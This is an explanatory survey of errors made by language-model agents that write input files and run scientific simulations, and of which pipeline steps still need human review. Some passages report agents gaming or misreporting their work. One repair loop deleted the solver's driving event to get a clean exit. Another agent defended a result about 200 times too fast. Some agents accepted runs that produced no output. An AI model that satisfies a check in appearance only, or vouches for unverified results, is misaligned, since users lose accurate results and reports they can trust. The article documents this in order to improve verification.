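# Errors in scientific simulation pipelines run by language-model agents, and the steps that need a human check

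## What is a simulation pipeline run by a language-model agent, and what counts as an error?

A scientific simulation predicts how a physical system behaves by using a computer to solve the equations that describe it. Researchers usually run an established program, called a solver, instead of writing their own. Examples are LAMMPS for the motion of atoms, OpenFOAM for fluid flow, FLUKA for radiation, MOOSE for problems in which several kinds of physics interact, and GEOS for fluids and rock underground. Researchers write an input file, a text file that specifies the geometry, materials, equations, starting state and numerical settings for one run. They then turn the solver's raw output into numbers and plots, a step called post-processing. The simulation pipeline is the whole process, from the scientific request to the reported result.

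Language-model agents now do much of this work. *Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026) describes an agent as a system that uses a language model to interpret a task and select the next action. The agent acts through tools, which are programs the model can call to do things like edit a file, submit a job to a computing cluster, or search a manual. The model writes the call as text, ordinary software runs it, and the output goes back into the model's prompt, where it influences the next call.

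### From the request to the reported number

In *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, Park, Chung and colleagues (2026) built an agent system named Paimon and tested it on a problem from battery research, calculating how fast lithium ions diffuse through a liquid electrolyte. The user types a short request for a quick run at 298 K and 1 atmosphere, with a stated concentration of the salt LiPF₆ in a named solvent, using SevenNet-0, a machine-learned model of the forces between atoms. Paimon should return a single number, the diffusion coefficient.

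The method is molecular dynamics. The solver computes the force on every atom, moves all the atoms forward by a short time step, and repeats. A typical time step is one or two femtoseconds (1 fs is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so a nanosecond of simulated time takes half a million steps or more.

The agent first has to interpret the request, which leaves most of the simulation unspecified, including the number of molecules and the length of the run. Paimon fills these gaps using a procedure that an expert wrote in ordinary prose. The procedure calls for 950 to 1,150 atoms, and only one combination of salt and solvent molecules fits both that range and the requested concentration. The next step is to settle the physics and the data, which include the force model, a correction for the weak attraction between molecules, the atomic masses, and whether to hold pressure or volume constant. The user named the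 force model in this case, but the agent picks one when the user does not.

Next the agent writes the input file. Language models reproduce common commands well and rare ones badly, so many systems add retrieval, in which a search program finds the relevant pages of the solver's manual and places them in the prompt. This helps with GEOS, for example, because its input format changes between releases and, by Taverniers and colleagues' count, has roughly 275 element types and nearly 3,000 attributes.

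The solver then runs the simulation. In the electrolyte procedure, it first simulates 1 ns in steps of 2 fs, with hydrogen atoms given the mass of tritium because heavier atoms vibrate more slowly and allow a longer step. The agent then restores the ordinary mass, cuts the step to 1 fs and simulates another 0.4 ns, for a total of 900,000 steps before the measurement begins. If the solver stops with an error, the agent reads the message, changes the input and tries again, in a cycle called the repair loop.

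Post-processing starts before the last run does. The agent averages the density over the final 0.2 ns, finds the snapshot closest to that average, and launches from it the run that yields the measurement, 1.1 ns at fixed volume. From the recorded positions of the lithium ions it computes their mean squared displacement, which for diffusing particles in three dimensions grows along a straight line:

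⟨|r(t) − r(0)|²⟩ = 6Dt

The slope gives the diffusion coefficient D. Under the procedure, the result is accepted only if the straight line fits with an R² of at least 0.97. Otherwise, the simulation must run for another nanosecond. In Paimon, the agent applies this rule. The full sequence takes about twelve hours on a graphics processor.

Paimon is a multi-agent design in which one agent, the orchestrator, plans the work and assigns subtasks to executors, each of which handles a single software package. A single-agent design puts all the tools and instructions into one model's context. It generates less text, but Park and colleagues found that its long, continuous transcripts took more work to check for errors than a set of bounded subtasks. A pipeline can also leave some steps to ordinary code. In the GEOS system of Taverniers and colleagues, such code converts units, calculates starting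 pressures and runs the checks, while the language model interprets the request and writes whatever the code has no rule for.

### Verification, validation and fidelity

Engineers used the terms verification and validation for two checks on a simulation long before language models existed. Verification is checking whether the computation solves the chosen equations correctly. Validation is checking whether those equations describe the real system well enough for the intended use. *What is Verification and Validation?*, a leaflet from the engineering organisations NAFEMS and ASME, assigns verification to mathematics and validation to physics.

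Both checks assume that the input file states the problem its author had in mind. That assumption was never quite safe, and it is less safe when the author is a language model working from someone else's two-line request. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a check before the other two for fidelity to the request, meaning whether the input file encodes the problem the user asked for.

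The three can differ, as simulations of water show. Experiments put the self-diffusion coefficient of liquid water at room temperature at 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ cm²/s. In *In silico simulations of erythrocyte aquaporins with quantitative in vitro validation*, a popular model of the water molecule called TIP3P gave 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ cm²/s, and another called TIP4P/2005 gave 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ cm²/s. *Getting the intermolecular forces correct* lists a similar value for TIP3P, 5.72 × 10⁻⁵ cm²/s.

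Suppose a user asks for TIP3P, perhaps because it comes with the protein model they plan to use, and the agent runs it accurately. The result passes verification and fidelity but fails validation, because real water diffuses more slowly. If the agent instead substitutes TIP4P/2005 without telling the user, the result passes verification and validation but fails fidelity. Comparison with experiment would make the substitution look like a success, but anyone comparing the number with other TIP3P results would unknowingly be comparing different models. In the third case, the user asks for TIP4P/2005 and leaves the time step open, and the agent runs that model with a step far too long for the solver to follow the molecules' motion. The model is adequate and the agent followed the request, but the result fails verification because it is not the number that the model's equations imply.

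Checks on physical behaviour can miss a simulation that differs from the one requested. Taverniers and colleagues give the example of carbon dioxide injected into a closed underground reservoir. A mass-balance check compares the amount of gas in storage with the amount injected. The two agree at any injection rate, so the check passes even if the agent used the wrong rate.

### Benign, loud and silent errors

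Most of the mistakes agents make are ones that human users also make. Ansys' *User Errors*, part of the documentation of a commercial fluid-dynamics code, lists users' mistakes in boundary conditions, physical models, time steps, and post-processing, as well as their acceptance of solutions that have not converged. This list sorts errors by where they occur. Park and colleagues sort them by what they do to the result and whether anyone would notice, which matters more for deciding what to check.

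A benign error is a departure from the request that does not materially change the scientific result. A loud error causes a crash or an obviously unphysical result. With a silent error, the run finishes and gives a plausible but wrong answer. Terms vary in the literature; *Autonomous Quantum Simulation through Large Language Model Agents* (2026) uses "implementation errors" for code that runs without exceptions but gives incorrect results.

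The same setting can produce a benign, silent or loud error. Suppose the user requests a time step of 2 fs. If the agent writes 1 fs, the error is benign because the physics is fine, though the run needs twice as many steps. If it writes 3 fs, the error is silent because the run finishes but with corrupted thermodynamics. If it writes 10 fs, the error is loud because the simulation crashes at once.

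The reason lies in the fastest vibrations in the system. Bonds to hydrogen oscillate with a period of about 10 fs. For an ideal spring with true angular frequency ω, the standard Verlet method for advancing the atoms produces a different frequency ω′, given by

sin(ω′Δt/2) = ωΔt/2

where Δt is the time step. With a period of 10 fs, the computed vibration runs about 2% too fast at a step of 1 fs, 8% too fast at 2 fs and 30% too fast at 3 fs. Once Δt exceeds the period divided by π, here about 3.2 fs, the right-hand side is greater than 1 and the equation has no real solution. The computed motion then grows without limit and the run blows up. So a 3 fs step sits just inside the region where the solver still finishes.

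The borders are matters of degree, as Park and colleagues say, and they depend on the set-up. *Removing fastest degrees of freedom*, a page in the manual of GROMACS, another molecular-dynamics code, gives a maximum time step of about 3 fs when the solver holds bond lengths fixed. The fastest remaining motion is then a bending vibration with a period of 13 fs, and the rule of thumb is at least five steps per period. By that rule, the time step that counts as a silent error in the example above is at the limit of what is acceptable.

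Whether a setting counts as an error also depends on the quantity wanted. Asthagiri and Beck (2023), in *Equilibration between Translational and Rotational Modes in Molecular Dynamics Simulations*, tested the very common 2 fs time step for rigid water molecules. In a correct simulation, the molecules' rotation and translation have the same temperature. At 2 fs the rotational temperature was lower, and the two agreed only at 0.5 fs. The diffusion coefficient barely changed with the step, but the entropy change when water makes room for a small cavity was −18.6 cal/mol·K at 2 fs and −12.8 at 0.5 fs, a difference of nearly 50%. A 2 fs step is therefore harmless when computing diffusion but causes a silent error when computing that entropy change.

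An error's class can depend on what the agent writes in its final report. When Paimon gave a diffusion coefficient from a fit that had not converged, Park and colleagues counted the error as benign if the agent warned the user and as silent if it did not.

Even an obvious error can go uncaught when an agent runs the pipeline. *PRBench* (2026), a test of agents on reproducing physics papers, describes scripts that ran to completion and produced zero output, and notes that the agent typically accepts what it has in such cases. A person would have stopped to investigate. In *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026), an agent defended a surface reaction that ran roughly 200 times too fast, in a simulation that had converged and conserved mass almost perfectly.

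### Where errors come from, and why a finished run proves little

Park and colleagues trace failures to three sources. The first is the language model, which may invent a command, ignore an instruction or write wrong code. The second is the system around it, for instance a written procedure that lacks a necessary detail. They call these "LLM misalignment" and "system misalignment", where "misalignment" means only a failure to do the task as intended and does not imply hidden goals. The third source is outside the agent and consists of wrong data in the reference literature, the limits of the force model and numerical instability. Most errors come from the model or the system, and these two sources can be hard to tell apart because better information in the prompt can often prevent a model's mistake.

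Some of the outside limits are errors and others are uncertainties. The NPARC Alliance's *Glossary of Verification and Validation Terms*, a reference for fluid-dynamics simulation, defines an error as a recognisable deficiency that does not come from lack of knowledge, and an uncertainty as a potential deficiency that does. Choosing the TIP3P water model to predict how fast real water diffuses is an error, because the relevant figures are already published. How well a force model performs on a solvent that nobody has measured is an uncertainty, and inspecting the agent's work will not remove it.

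Any of these sources can produce a silent error, and silent errors make agents hard to check. Benign errors waste computing time. Loud errors require a rerun, and the repair loop is meant to handle them. The loop relies on the solver's error messages and its exit status, a number that a program returns when it stops, with zero meaning that it reported no failure. A run with a silent error, by definition, returns zero, just as a correct run does.

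Song and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write input files for 220 MOOSE simulations and compared the results with versions written by experts. Of the 145 files that ran, 59 satisfied every check, 59 were shown to encode a different problem, and the comparison left 27 undecided. A test of whether the file runs would accept all 145. Requiring the solver to reach the end doesn't help much either. Across the three models in that part of the study, between 39% and 56% of the inputs that ran to completion still departed from the expert version. A repair loop that aims only for a clean exit can make the input worse. While developing their GEOS system, Taverniers and colleagues saw a rewrite clear some warnings by deleting the event that drove the solver, which then exited without taking a time step.

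A simulation's output can reveal some silent errors, although Park and colleagues hold that such errors leave no signal there and that only inspection of the input script can catch them. Asthagiri and Beck found the time-step problem in rigid water through an output log, after one of them noticed that the average temperature was about 1 K below the target in run after run. The solver had printed the temperature all along, but it took a person who knew what the temperature should be to think the difference was worth explaining.

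## What did an early agent pipeline leave to people, and what slipped through?

*AutoFLUKA* (Ndum, Tao and colleagues, October 2024) describes an agent that ran the solver FLUKA from one typed request. The paper's workflow diagram leaves two steps to a person, who checks the layout of the input file at step 3 and judges whether the results are accurate at step 9. The system used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, now several generations old, so its mistakes are a poor guide to how often current agents err. But the paper includes long logs, which contain errors that Ndum and colleagues do not mention.

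FLUKA is a Monte Carlo code. It follows particles one at a time through a model of the apparatus, uses random numbers to determine where each one collides and what the collision produces, and averages the results over many particles. MCNP is better known in nuclear engineering, but it is regulated and Ndum had no access to it, according to Texas A&M Engineering's *Using text generating AI to power nuclear research* (2025).

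### What the agent did and what people did

The main test case comes from the FLUKA manual. A proton beam with a momentum of 50 GeV/c hits two slabs of beryllium, and the user wants to know how many pions (short-lived particles) the collisions produce at each energy. The agent reads 21 parameters from a spreadsheet file and inserts them into a template to write five input files. The files differ only in their random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random numbers, so they give independent samples of the same experiment. The agent then runs FLUKA, converts the binary output to text, checks the statistical uncertainty and plots the spectra.

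Ndum and colleagues wrote most of this in advance as ordinary Python tools, and the model chooses which tool to call next. Some of the tools are fairly crude. For instance, you can't tell from the name of a FLUKA output file which of six conversion programs can read it, so the decoding tool tries them until one works.

A person has to make the template from an input file that already runs correctly and gives the expected results. This matters because the geometry, materials and physics settings all come from the template or the user's parameter file, and the agent can't test them. If the template specifies the wrong material, all five copies do too, and averaging their results doesn't remove the error.

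Step 3 includes a person because FLUKA, which is written in Fortran, reads numbers by their position on the line. Each keyword is followed by six ten-character fields, and a number's meaning depends on its field. If only the first two characters of 1250.0 fall in one field, FLUKA reads 12 there and 50.0 in the next. If a value on the line that defines the beam moves one field to the right, a 50 meant as the momentum becomes the spread in momentum, and the momentum reverts to a default. Both lines may still be valid input, in which case FLUKA would not reject them. Ndum and colleagues wrote formatting code that aligns each value at column 21 whatever its length, but they still wanted a human check, which they describe as time-consuming.

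They also built a multi-agent version, with a supervisor and a separate worker agent for each tool. The supervisor chose a worker by writing its name as text, and it kept naming the wrong worker or one that did not exist. Making requests more detailed and removing workers the task did not need reduced these errors. The single-agent version made fewer of them and produced the main results, but its descriptions of all the tools had to fit into GPT-4o's limit of 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

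### Fifty-five million particles, five times over

A Monte Carlo result has a statistical uncertainty because it averages over a finite number of random events. If the contributions of single particles are independent and have standard deviation σ, the average over N particles has standard deviation σ/√N. The uncertainty U therefore falls as 1/√N, and the number of particles needed to get from U₁ down to U₂ is

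N₂ = N₁ (U₁/U₂)²

Ndum and colleagues had the agent apply this rule to one summary figure, the average of the uncertainties in all the energy bins, weighted by the number of counts in each. The first run simulated 600,000 particles in each of the five files, 3,000,000 in total, and the average uncertainty was 42.73%. The user had asked for less than 10%, so

N₂ = 3,000,000 × (42.73/10)² ≈ 54.8 million

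The agent wrote a short, correct Python program for this calculation. The answer was 55 million particles in total across all five files, or about 11 million per file. But the agent entered 55,000,000 in the parameter that each file reads, so the second run would have simulated 275 million particles, five times too many.

The paper does not mention this error, which is inferred from two entries in its logs. In the first run, a parameter of 600,000 gave a total of 3,000,000 particles, so the pipeline does not divide the number among the files. The run time also grew from 35 seconds to 1 hour 16 minutes, a factor of 132. The particles per file would have grown by a factor of 92 if each file ran 55 million, but only 18 if each ran 11 million. Neither factor matches the increase in run time exactly, but 92 is much closer. These logs are from the October 2024 preprint; a journal version followed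 in 2025.

The error doesn't harm the physics. With 275 million particles, the average uncertainty should be about 4.5%, which is better than the user asked for. The error wastes about an hour of computing, since a correct second run would have taken roughly 15 minutes. That is a small loss here, but the same error would turn a one-day run into a five-day run.

A second case in the paper, the design of a radiation detector, contains a worse version of the same mistake. Ten files with 1,000 particles each gave an uncertainty of 10.09%, but the request was for less than 2%. The formula gives about 254,500 particles in total, or 25,450 per file. The agent settled on 400,000 and said it would write this number into the parameter file, which would mean 4 million particles in total, about sixteen times too many. It is unclear where the 400,000 came from.

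Both slips happened to err toward more computation than necessary. If the pipeline had treated the parameter as a total and the agent had entered the number per file, the second run of the pion case would have had a fifth of the particles it needed and an uncertainty of about 22%. The agent would not have acted on it, because the prompt told it to skip the uncertainty check on the second pass. Ndum and colleagues wanted to avoid an endless cycle of reruns, since the uncertainty estimate is itself random and could land slightly above 10% again. A cap on the number of reruns would also have prevented this while keeping the check.

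### A precise answer can be wrong

Even when the uncertainty check runs, it measures only precision, meaning how much the answer would vary if the user repeated the run with different random numbers. It doesn't measure accuracy, which is how close the answer is to the correct one. A simulation with the wrong material converges just as steadily as a correct one, but on the wrong value.

Ndum and colleagues had met this problem in their own detector work. When they simulated 62 MeV protons in a thin gas, the spectrum of deposited energy had spikes on its main peak. Using finer energy bins didn't remove them, and neither did lowering the energy at which FLUKA stops following a particle. After several days of messages, a FLUKA expert traced the spikes to the physics settings, so simulating more particles would only have made them clearer. The fix included producing and following electrons down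 to the lowest energies that FLUKA allows, and simulating collisions in the gas individually instead of in groups.

People who knew the curve should be smooth could see the spikes in a plot, but a single wrong number has no such visible sign of error. In *PHITSBench* (Ji and Boriskina, 2026), an agent used PHITS, another particle-transport code, to calculate how strongly lead absorbs gamma rays. It got an absorption coefficient of 1.07 per centimetre, 14% below the reference value of 1.25, although the simulation's statistical error was only about 0.1%. The agent had counted all the photons in the beam's path, including scattered ones, but the coefficient depends only on photons that have not yet collided. *PHITSBench* calls this a modelling choice rather than an error in the transport calculation. That is fair, since PHITS did not cause the error, but a user who wanted the coefficient would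 still have the wrong value.

Post-processing errors can also go unnoticed, and the detector case in *AutoFLUKA* has two likely examples. The detector measures lineal energy, which is the energy a particle deposits in a small volume divided by the average path length through it. The user set the diameter of that volume to 50 nanometres, and the gas density in the log matches the value Ndum and colleagues give for that diameter. But the log of the tool that computed the final spectrum lists 300 nanometres. If the tool used that value, every lineal energy came out six times too small. The printed log may combine several runs, and it also gives the uncertainty target as 10% where the request specified 2%, so it is not certain that the published spectrum has this error.

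The other example is a Python function that AutoFLUKA's question-answering assistant wrote, to work out the uncertainty of a figure for how damaging the radiation is. One step requires the dose distribution

d(y) = y f(y) / y_F

where y is the lineal energy, f(y) its frequency distribution and y_F its mean. The assistant stated this formula correctly in words and symbols. Its code computes y_F × f / y_F instead. The two y_F cancel, and the dose distribution becomes a copy of the frequency distribution. The function could not have done better, since y is not among its inputs, and it would run without complaint. Ndum and colleagues modified the function before they built it into their tools. They do not describe the changes, so a person may well have caught this one.

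They were more impressed with the assistant's answer about the spikes, which repeated the expert's recommendations within seconds. But they had already loaded the forum discussion into its documents, so this tested whether it could look up an answer and was only a weak test of diagnosis. The assistant's first recommendation was to refine the bins, which the question had already ruled out.

### What later agents changed

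Later work has extended to other codes and relies less on a template. Cork and Page (2025) applied an assistant to MCNP in *MCNP Criticality Calculation Support using Cyclone Sage AI Assistant*. Hill and Ryoo (2026) built an agent for designing particle-physics experiments in *GRACE*. It generates detector geometries of three basic types and simulates them in Geant4, the standard toolkit in that field. Ndum moved on to reactor cooling, co-authoring *AutoSAM* (2026), whose agent assembles input files from PDFs, images and spreadsheets.

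Ji and Boriskina measured how much a working template helps. They gave GPT-5.4 three kinds of task in PHITS: editing a valid input file, repairing a broken one using the error message, and writing a complete file from a plain-English description. They ran each file and compared its output with a reference solution. Some versions of the system had the PHITS manual, and some also had a catalogue of PHITS's input rules, which a language model extracted from the source code and an expert corrected. The last two versions in the table could also run PHITS and revise their work.

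| Version of GPT-5.4 | Edit (65 tasks) | Repair (131) | Write from scratch (86) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No PHITS documents | 95% | 70% | 0% |
| Manual | 92% | 84% | 33% |
| Manual and catalogue | 95% | 89% | 57% |
| Same, custom multi-agent system | not tested | not tested | 66% |
| Same, general coding agent (Codex CLI) | not tested | not tested | 73% |

The model hardly needed documentation when it started from a valid file. Without a valid file, it failed every time until it had documentation. Ndum and colleagues were therefore right to insist on a working template in 2024. Starting from a template still matters in 2026, though much less for an agent that has good documentation and can test its own files. The bottom two rows do not show whether one agent is better than several, because the coding agent had more freedom to iterate and cost about six times as much per task.

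Software now does much of the layout check at step 3. *CardSharp* (2025), a Python library that needs no language model, writes MCNP input files from named quantities, partly to prevent formatting errors. In *Generating a simple silicon detector simulation with an open-weight large language model*, Bamber and Wong (2026) gave their agent a syntax checker for TOPAS, a program that controls Geant4 through text files. The checker finds duplicate parameters, missing components and wrong data types, but does not test the physics.

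To check the physics, they automated a version of step 9. After each run, a statistical test compared the energy deposited in the silicon with that in a reference simulation, and the agent could try again if the two differed. Of 50 attempts at the same simple task, 21 matched the reference and 5 ran to the end but failed the comparison. Another 16 used up the model's context, typically after repeated searches of the documentation, and the remaining 8 ended without a result to compare. The test was sensitive enough to reject one spectrum whose width was off by about 2%, but it needs a correct simulation of the same set-up, which a researcher with a new problem does not have.

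Step 9 has to deal with most of the remaining errors. Ji and Boriskina examined the 29 input files that their multi-agent system got wrong when writing from scratch, and 25 of them ran without an error. In 19 of the 29, the fault was in the tally, the part of the input that specifies which quantity to record. In one case, the user wanted a particle current per unit of energy, but the agent chose the setting that doesn't divide by energy. In another, the agent left out the keyword for the requested quantity, so PHITS recorded its default quantity instead.

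The developers of PHITS saw the same thing with newer models and instructions they wrote themselves. In *Toward AI-Agent-Driven Particle Transport Simulations*, Sato, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) gave agents a set of searchable documents, a list of known pitfalls and a rule to check any new geometry before a full run. The agents, which included Codex and Claude Code, carried out five tasks ten times each. All 50 runs finished normally and met the required statistical uncertainty where the task set one.

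One task was to find how often cosmic-ray protons trigger a silicon detector inside an aluminium shell, with a statistical uncertainty below 10%. Eight of the ten runs gave between 23 and 26 counts per second, and the other two gave about 8. In those two, the agent had placed the particle source exactly on the outer surface of the shell, where PHITS can assign a particle to the wrong starting region. The agents had the PHITS manual, which warns against this, but did not find the warning in either run.

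Another task was to find how thick a polyethylene shield must be to bring the radiation dose from a neutron source below a limit. The answer is 29 cm, but two runs gave 26 cm because they left out the dose from gamma rays, which hydrogen in the plastic emits when it captures neutrons. A 26 cm shield would let through more than the permitted dose.

Sato and colleagues found these errors by comparing the ten runs and rereading the agents' files. A user who asks only once has no other runs to compare, and 8 counts per second looks as plausible as 24. Sato and colleagues conclude that users must routinely read the input files.

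## Why do agents write input files that the solver rejects?

GPT-5.4 failed on all 86 PHITS input files that it had to write from scratch without documentation, and models do little better with other solvers. In *MOOSEnger* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2026), GPT 5.2 wrote input files for 200 requested MOOSE simulations, and only 10 of the simulations finished. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model that a laboratory can run on its own computers, produced no working files. Such models write ordinary programs well, so the difficulty must be particular to simulation input.

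### What makes simulation input hard to write

One cause is a shortage of training examples. Researchers seldom publish their input files, so a model's training text contains far less LAMMPS or MOOSE input than Python code. The public files can also be hard to learn from. *MooseAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 8,000 input files from the MOOSE repository, and most had no comments explaining what they simulate.

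Agents can also get names wrong. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* that GEOS has separate components called DruckerPrager, ExtendedDruckerPrager, DruckerPragerHardening and ViscoDruckerPrager. Names also change between releases while old examples stay online, so a model can write a file that only an earlier version would accept.

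The lines of an input file also depend on each other. LAMMPS carries out commands in order, so a region has to exist before a later command can use it. In GEOS, a name from one section has to appear unchanged in others, and in OpenFOAM these dependencies extend across a directory of files. When the author leaves out a setting, the solver fills in a default, so a model cannot learn that value from the file.

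Python programmers can use a linter, a program that flags mistakes before the code runs. Simulation languages generally lack linters and compilers, as Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026) note in *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, so many mistakes come to light only when the solver reads the line. LAMMPS would stop at each of these three invented lines:

```
create_box  1 slab                  # no earlier line defines a region "slab"
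fix         1 all nvt temp 300 300  # the thermostat also needs a damping time
pair_style  reax                    # removed from LAMMPS; now reaxff
```

Agents can write input files that the solver rejects even when their models know the commands. *MDGYM* (Kumar, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 200 problems in LAMMPS and GROMACS and let them run the solvers. The four models behind the agents correctly answered 80% to 90% of test questions about the commands and the physics. But in LAMMPS, 28% of the error messages concerned commands that the solver could not read, and 47% concerned readable commands that did not fit together, such as a force model that did not match the data file. Only 11% came from simulations that became unstable while running. The rest came from requests for parallel or accelerator features that the computer did not have.

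### A test with 240 LAMMPS scripts

Holbrook and colleagues looked more closely at where scripts fail. They gave eight models three tasks and collected ten scripts from each model for each task. The models had to write each script in one go, without running LAMMPS. The easiest task was to hold a small aluminium crystal at 300 K and atmospheric pressure for 500 picoseconds. Another was to heat a nickel crystal steadily from 300 K to 2,500 K, so that it melts. The hardest was to fire one block of niobium at another at 2 km/s across a gap of 1.5 nanometres.

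Each script then went through four stages:

1. Normalising. A program deletes comments, writes out loops in full and replaces variables with their values, so that scripts with the same meaning look the same. A variable that it cannot work out counts as an error.
2. Parsing. A parser compares the script with a grammar of LAMMPS and turns it into a syntax tree, in which each command is a branch that holds its arguments. The parser can then detect a missing argument, or a word where a number belongs. It does not check the order of commands.
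3. A trial run of ten steps. If LAMMPS stops with an error, the program replaces the interatomic potential (the formula for the forces between atoms) with a null potential that exerts no force, and tries again. If this second run works, the fault was in the lines that specify the potential.
4. A checklist of physical conditions, such as the spacing of the crystal lattice, the time step and the heating rate. Experts applied it by hand for the five models released before 2026. Software applied it for the three newer ones, and it can misjudge scripts because there are many correct ways to write one.

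The table shows how many of each model's 30 scripts passed.

| Model | Parsed | Ran as written | Ran only with null potential | Fully correct | Checklist applied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23 | 8 | 8 | 7 | experts |
| GPT-4.1 | 24 | 8 | 13 | 7 | experts |
| o3 | 17 | 10 | 0 | 8 | experts |
| Claude Opus 4 | 29 | 10 | 10 | 9 | experts |
| GPT-5 | 18 | 12 | 3 | 10 | experts |
| GPT-5.4 | 24 | 8 | 0 | 7 | software |
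| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30 | 24 | 0 | 20 | software |
| GPT-5.5 | 28 | 18 | 5 | 14 | software |

The share of scripts that parsed rose from 74% for the older models to 91% for the newer ones, which came out about a year later. The share that ran as written rose from 32% to 55%. Most of this progress was on the easier tasks. Across all eight models, 58 of the 80 aluminium scripts were fully correct, but only 23 of the nickel scripts and 1 of the niobium scripts were.

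Only one of GPT-5's ten niobium scripts parsed, but it was the only correct niobium script from any model. All ten of Claude Opus 4.7's niobium scripts parsed and four ran, but none met the checklist. The software may have unfairly marked down some of the newer models' scripts, but it didn't affect the trial runs, in which only 9 of those models' 30 niobium scripts completed ten steps.

A fault in the line that selects the potential can be enough to stop a script from running. None of Claude Opus 4's ten nickel scripts ran as written, but all ten ran with the null potential, and eight of them met every other condition on the checklist. LAMMPS has several commands for closely related potentials used for metals, including eam, eam/alloy and eam/fs, and models often chose the wrong one. Nearly a third of the older models' scripts had a fault in this line. The test was somewhat harsh because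 the request did not name the variant and the models, unlike an agent with access to the potential file, could not open it to see its format.

GPT-5.4 routinely put the run_style command before the line that creates the simulation box. The parser accepted this order because each command was valid by itself, but LAMMPS rejected it. Several models also used a nonexistent command, "velocity add", to give the niobium projectile its speed. The correct command is "velocity set" with the option "sum yes". Holbrook and colleagues found "velocity add" in one forum post but not in the documentation.

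Some errors get past both the parser and LAMMPS. The niobium scripts used units in which 2 km/s is 20 ångströms per picosecond, but models frequently entered 2000. LAMMPS would accept this number and fire the projectile a hundred times too fast.

Holbrook and colleagues then packaged the three automated stages as a tool that an agent can call while writing a script. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each wrote one script per task with the tool, and experts judged five of the six correct. The sixth, by Sonnet 4.6, passed every automated stage even though it multiplied by the lattice spacing one extra time, which made the niobium system 3.3 times too large in each direction.

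Five out of six is a big improvement, but it's hard to say how much of it came from the checks. The checks found few errors in the agents' first drafts, so there was little to repair. The tool also included a guide to common mistakes, which Holbrook and colleagues had compiled from the earlier failures on the same three tasks. A fair test of the tool would need new tasks and more than six scripts.

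### Documentation, examples and templates

Retrieval supplies the knowledge that the model lacks. Zhang and colleagues built MooseAgent, which searches input files from the MOOSE repository. A search for "heat conduction" can miss a file that has no comments, so they had a language model look up the file's components in the MOOSE documentation, then add comments and a summary. For each request, MooseAgent retrieves similar files, writes a new one and runs it. If MOOSE reports errors, MooseAgent has at most three rounds to correct them.

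MooseAgent always produced an input file that ran for steady heat conduction, linear elasticity and the solidification of a metal. It succeeded in 60% of attempts at a plasticity problem and 40% at a plate that deforms when heated. These figures count every file that ran, including any that gave wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues did not test the system without the added comments, so the benefit of the comments is unknown.

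Retrieved pages take up space in the model's context, and Bamber and Wong's detector agent often ran out of context. Its successful runs ended with a median of 88,000 tokens in the context, while the runs that ran out had reached 159,000 to 219,000. The model may also ignore the pages it retrieves.

A template, like the one in AutoFLUKA, leaves the model less to write. Taverniers and colleagues used example cases as templates in OpenFOAM for the standard problem of a collapsing column of water, and all ten attempts passed the checks on structure and on the range of the computed values. In a separate comparison, 10% passed with only written instructions, and between 50% and 60% passed when ordinary code also built parts of the input from fixed rules.

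But a template only covers what its author foresaw. *LARA-HPC* (Dawson, Beal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of calculating the energy needed to split a molecule into atoms. A researcher may want to change the treatment of the inner electrons or repeat the calculation on a finer grid. Each change can require another variant of the template, and the number of variants grows quickly.

### Schemas and dry runs

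A schema is a formal list of the elements and attributes that a solver accepts, and software can automatically check an input file against it. GEOS has a schema, but LAMMPS does not, so Holbrook and colleagues had to write their own grammar, which covers only some LAMMPS commands.

A schema can reject a name that doesn't exist, but it can't tell when a valid name is in the wrong place. In tests by Ho and colleagues, an agent wrote the GEOS attribute TPFAstabilization where the reference file had contactStabilization, and the schema check did not prevent it. A file that satisfies the schema may also be unusable. With the help of documentation, Taverniers and colleagues got all 20 GEOS files to satisfy the schema, but none led to an acceptable simulation.

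In a dry run, the solver reads the input, tests whether it can set up the calculation and stops before the main computation. This can find errors that a schema misses, because it applies the solver's own rules, including some about the physical set-up. Dawson and colleagues recommend dry runs for supercomputers, where a job may wait a long time in a queue and a failed one wastes computing time. A dry run is possible only if the solver offers one. Neither a dry run nor a ten-step trial can show what would happen later in the simulation.

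MOOSEnger, an agent system from Idaho National Laboratory, combines several of these checks. *Deploying Frontier Agentic Technology in MOOSEnger, a Multiphysics-Capable AI Assistant* (Abulawi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes their order, which starts with those that take the least computation. The system first looks for unbalanced brackets and duplicate blocks, then for unknown names and parameters. A language server, the kind of program that underlines mistakes in a code editor, gives the line and column of further errors. MOOSE then checks the file in its check-only mode, and a short test run can follow. In one example, the agent corrected three errors in a model of a bending reactor duct, including invalid solver parameters and a wrong block name. The whole job took 86 seconds, though the agent could read a published version of the same model.

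With MOOSEnger, GPT 5.2 produced input files that ran for 179 of the 200 requests, up from 10 without it, and Gemma 4 31B produced 153, up from none. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the checks, the retrieval and the repeated attempts, but together they made far more difference than the choice of model.

### Adapters for general coding agents

MOOSEnger is a large system for one solver. Ho and colleagues tried a smaller addition, called SIGA, to an existing coding agent, Claude Code. They left the agent and its model unchanged and supplied only the rules of GEOS, in up to four parts:

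- a one-page summary of common GEOS names and patterns, which is always in the prompt
- a search tool for the documentation and examples
- a schema checker that the agent can call while it works
- a program that runs when the agent tries to finish, and sends it back to work if the files are missing, unreadable or invalid.

Each file received a score from 0 to 1 for its similarity to an expert's version. On ten difficult tasks, the average rose from 0.720 for the plain agent to 0.789 for the best version of SIGA. The standard deviation between repeated runs fell from 0.081 to 0.012. Another version of SIGA had a slightly lower average and a standard deviation of 0.005. Most of the gain came from two tasks on which the plain agent sometimes did very badly. In one run, it left a file that GEOS could not have read. On the easier tasks, SIGA did not increase the number of perfect files or clearly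 reduce the number of wrong values. The score measures only similarity, so a file with a high score might not run.

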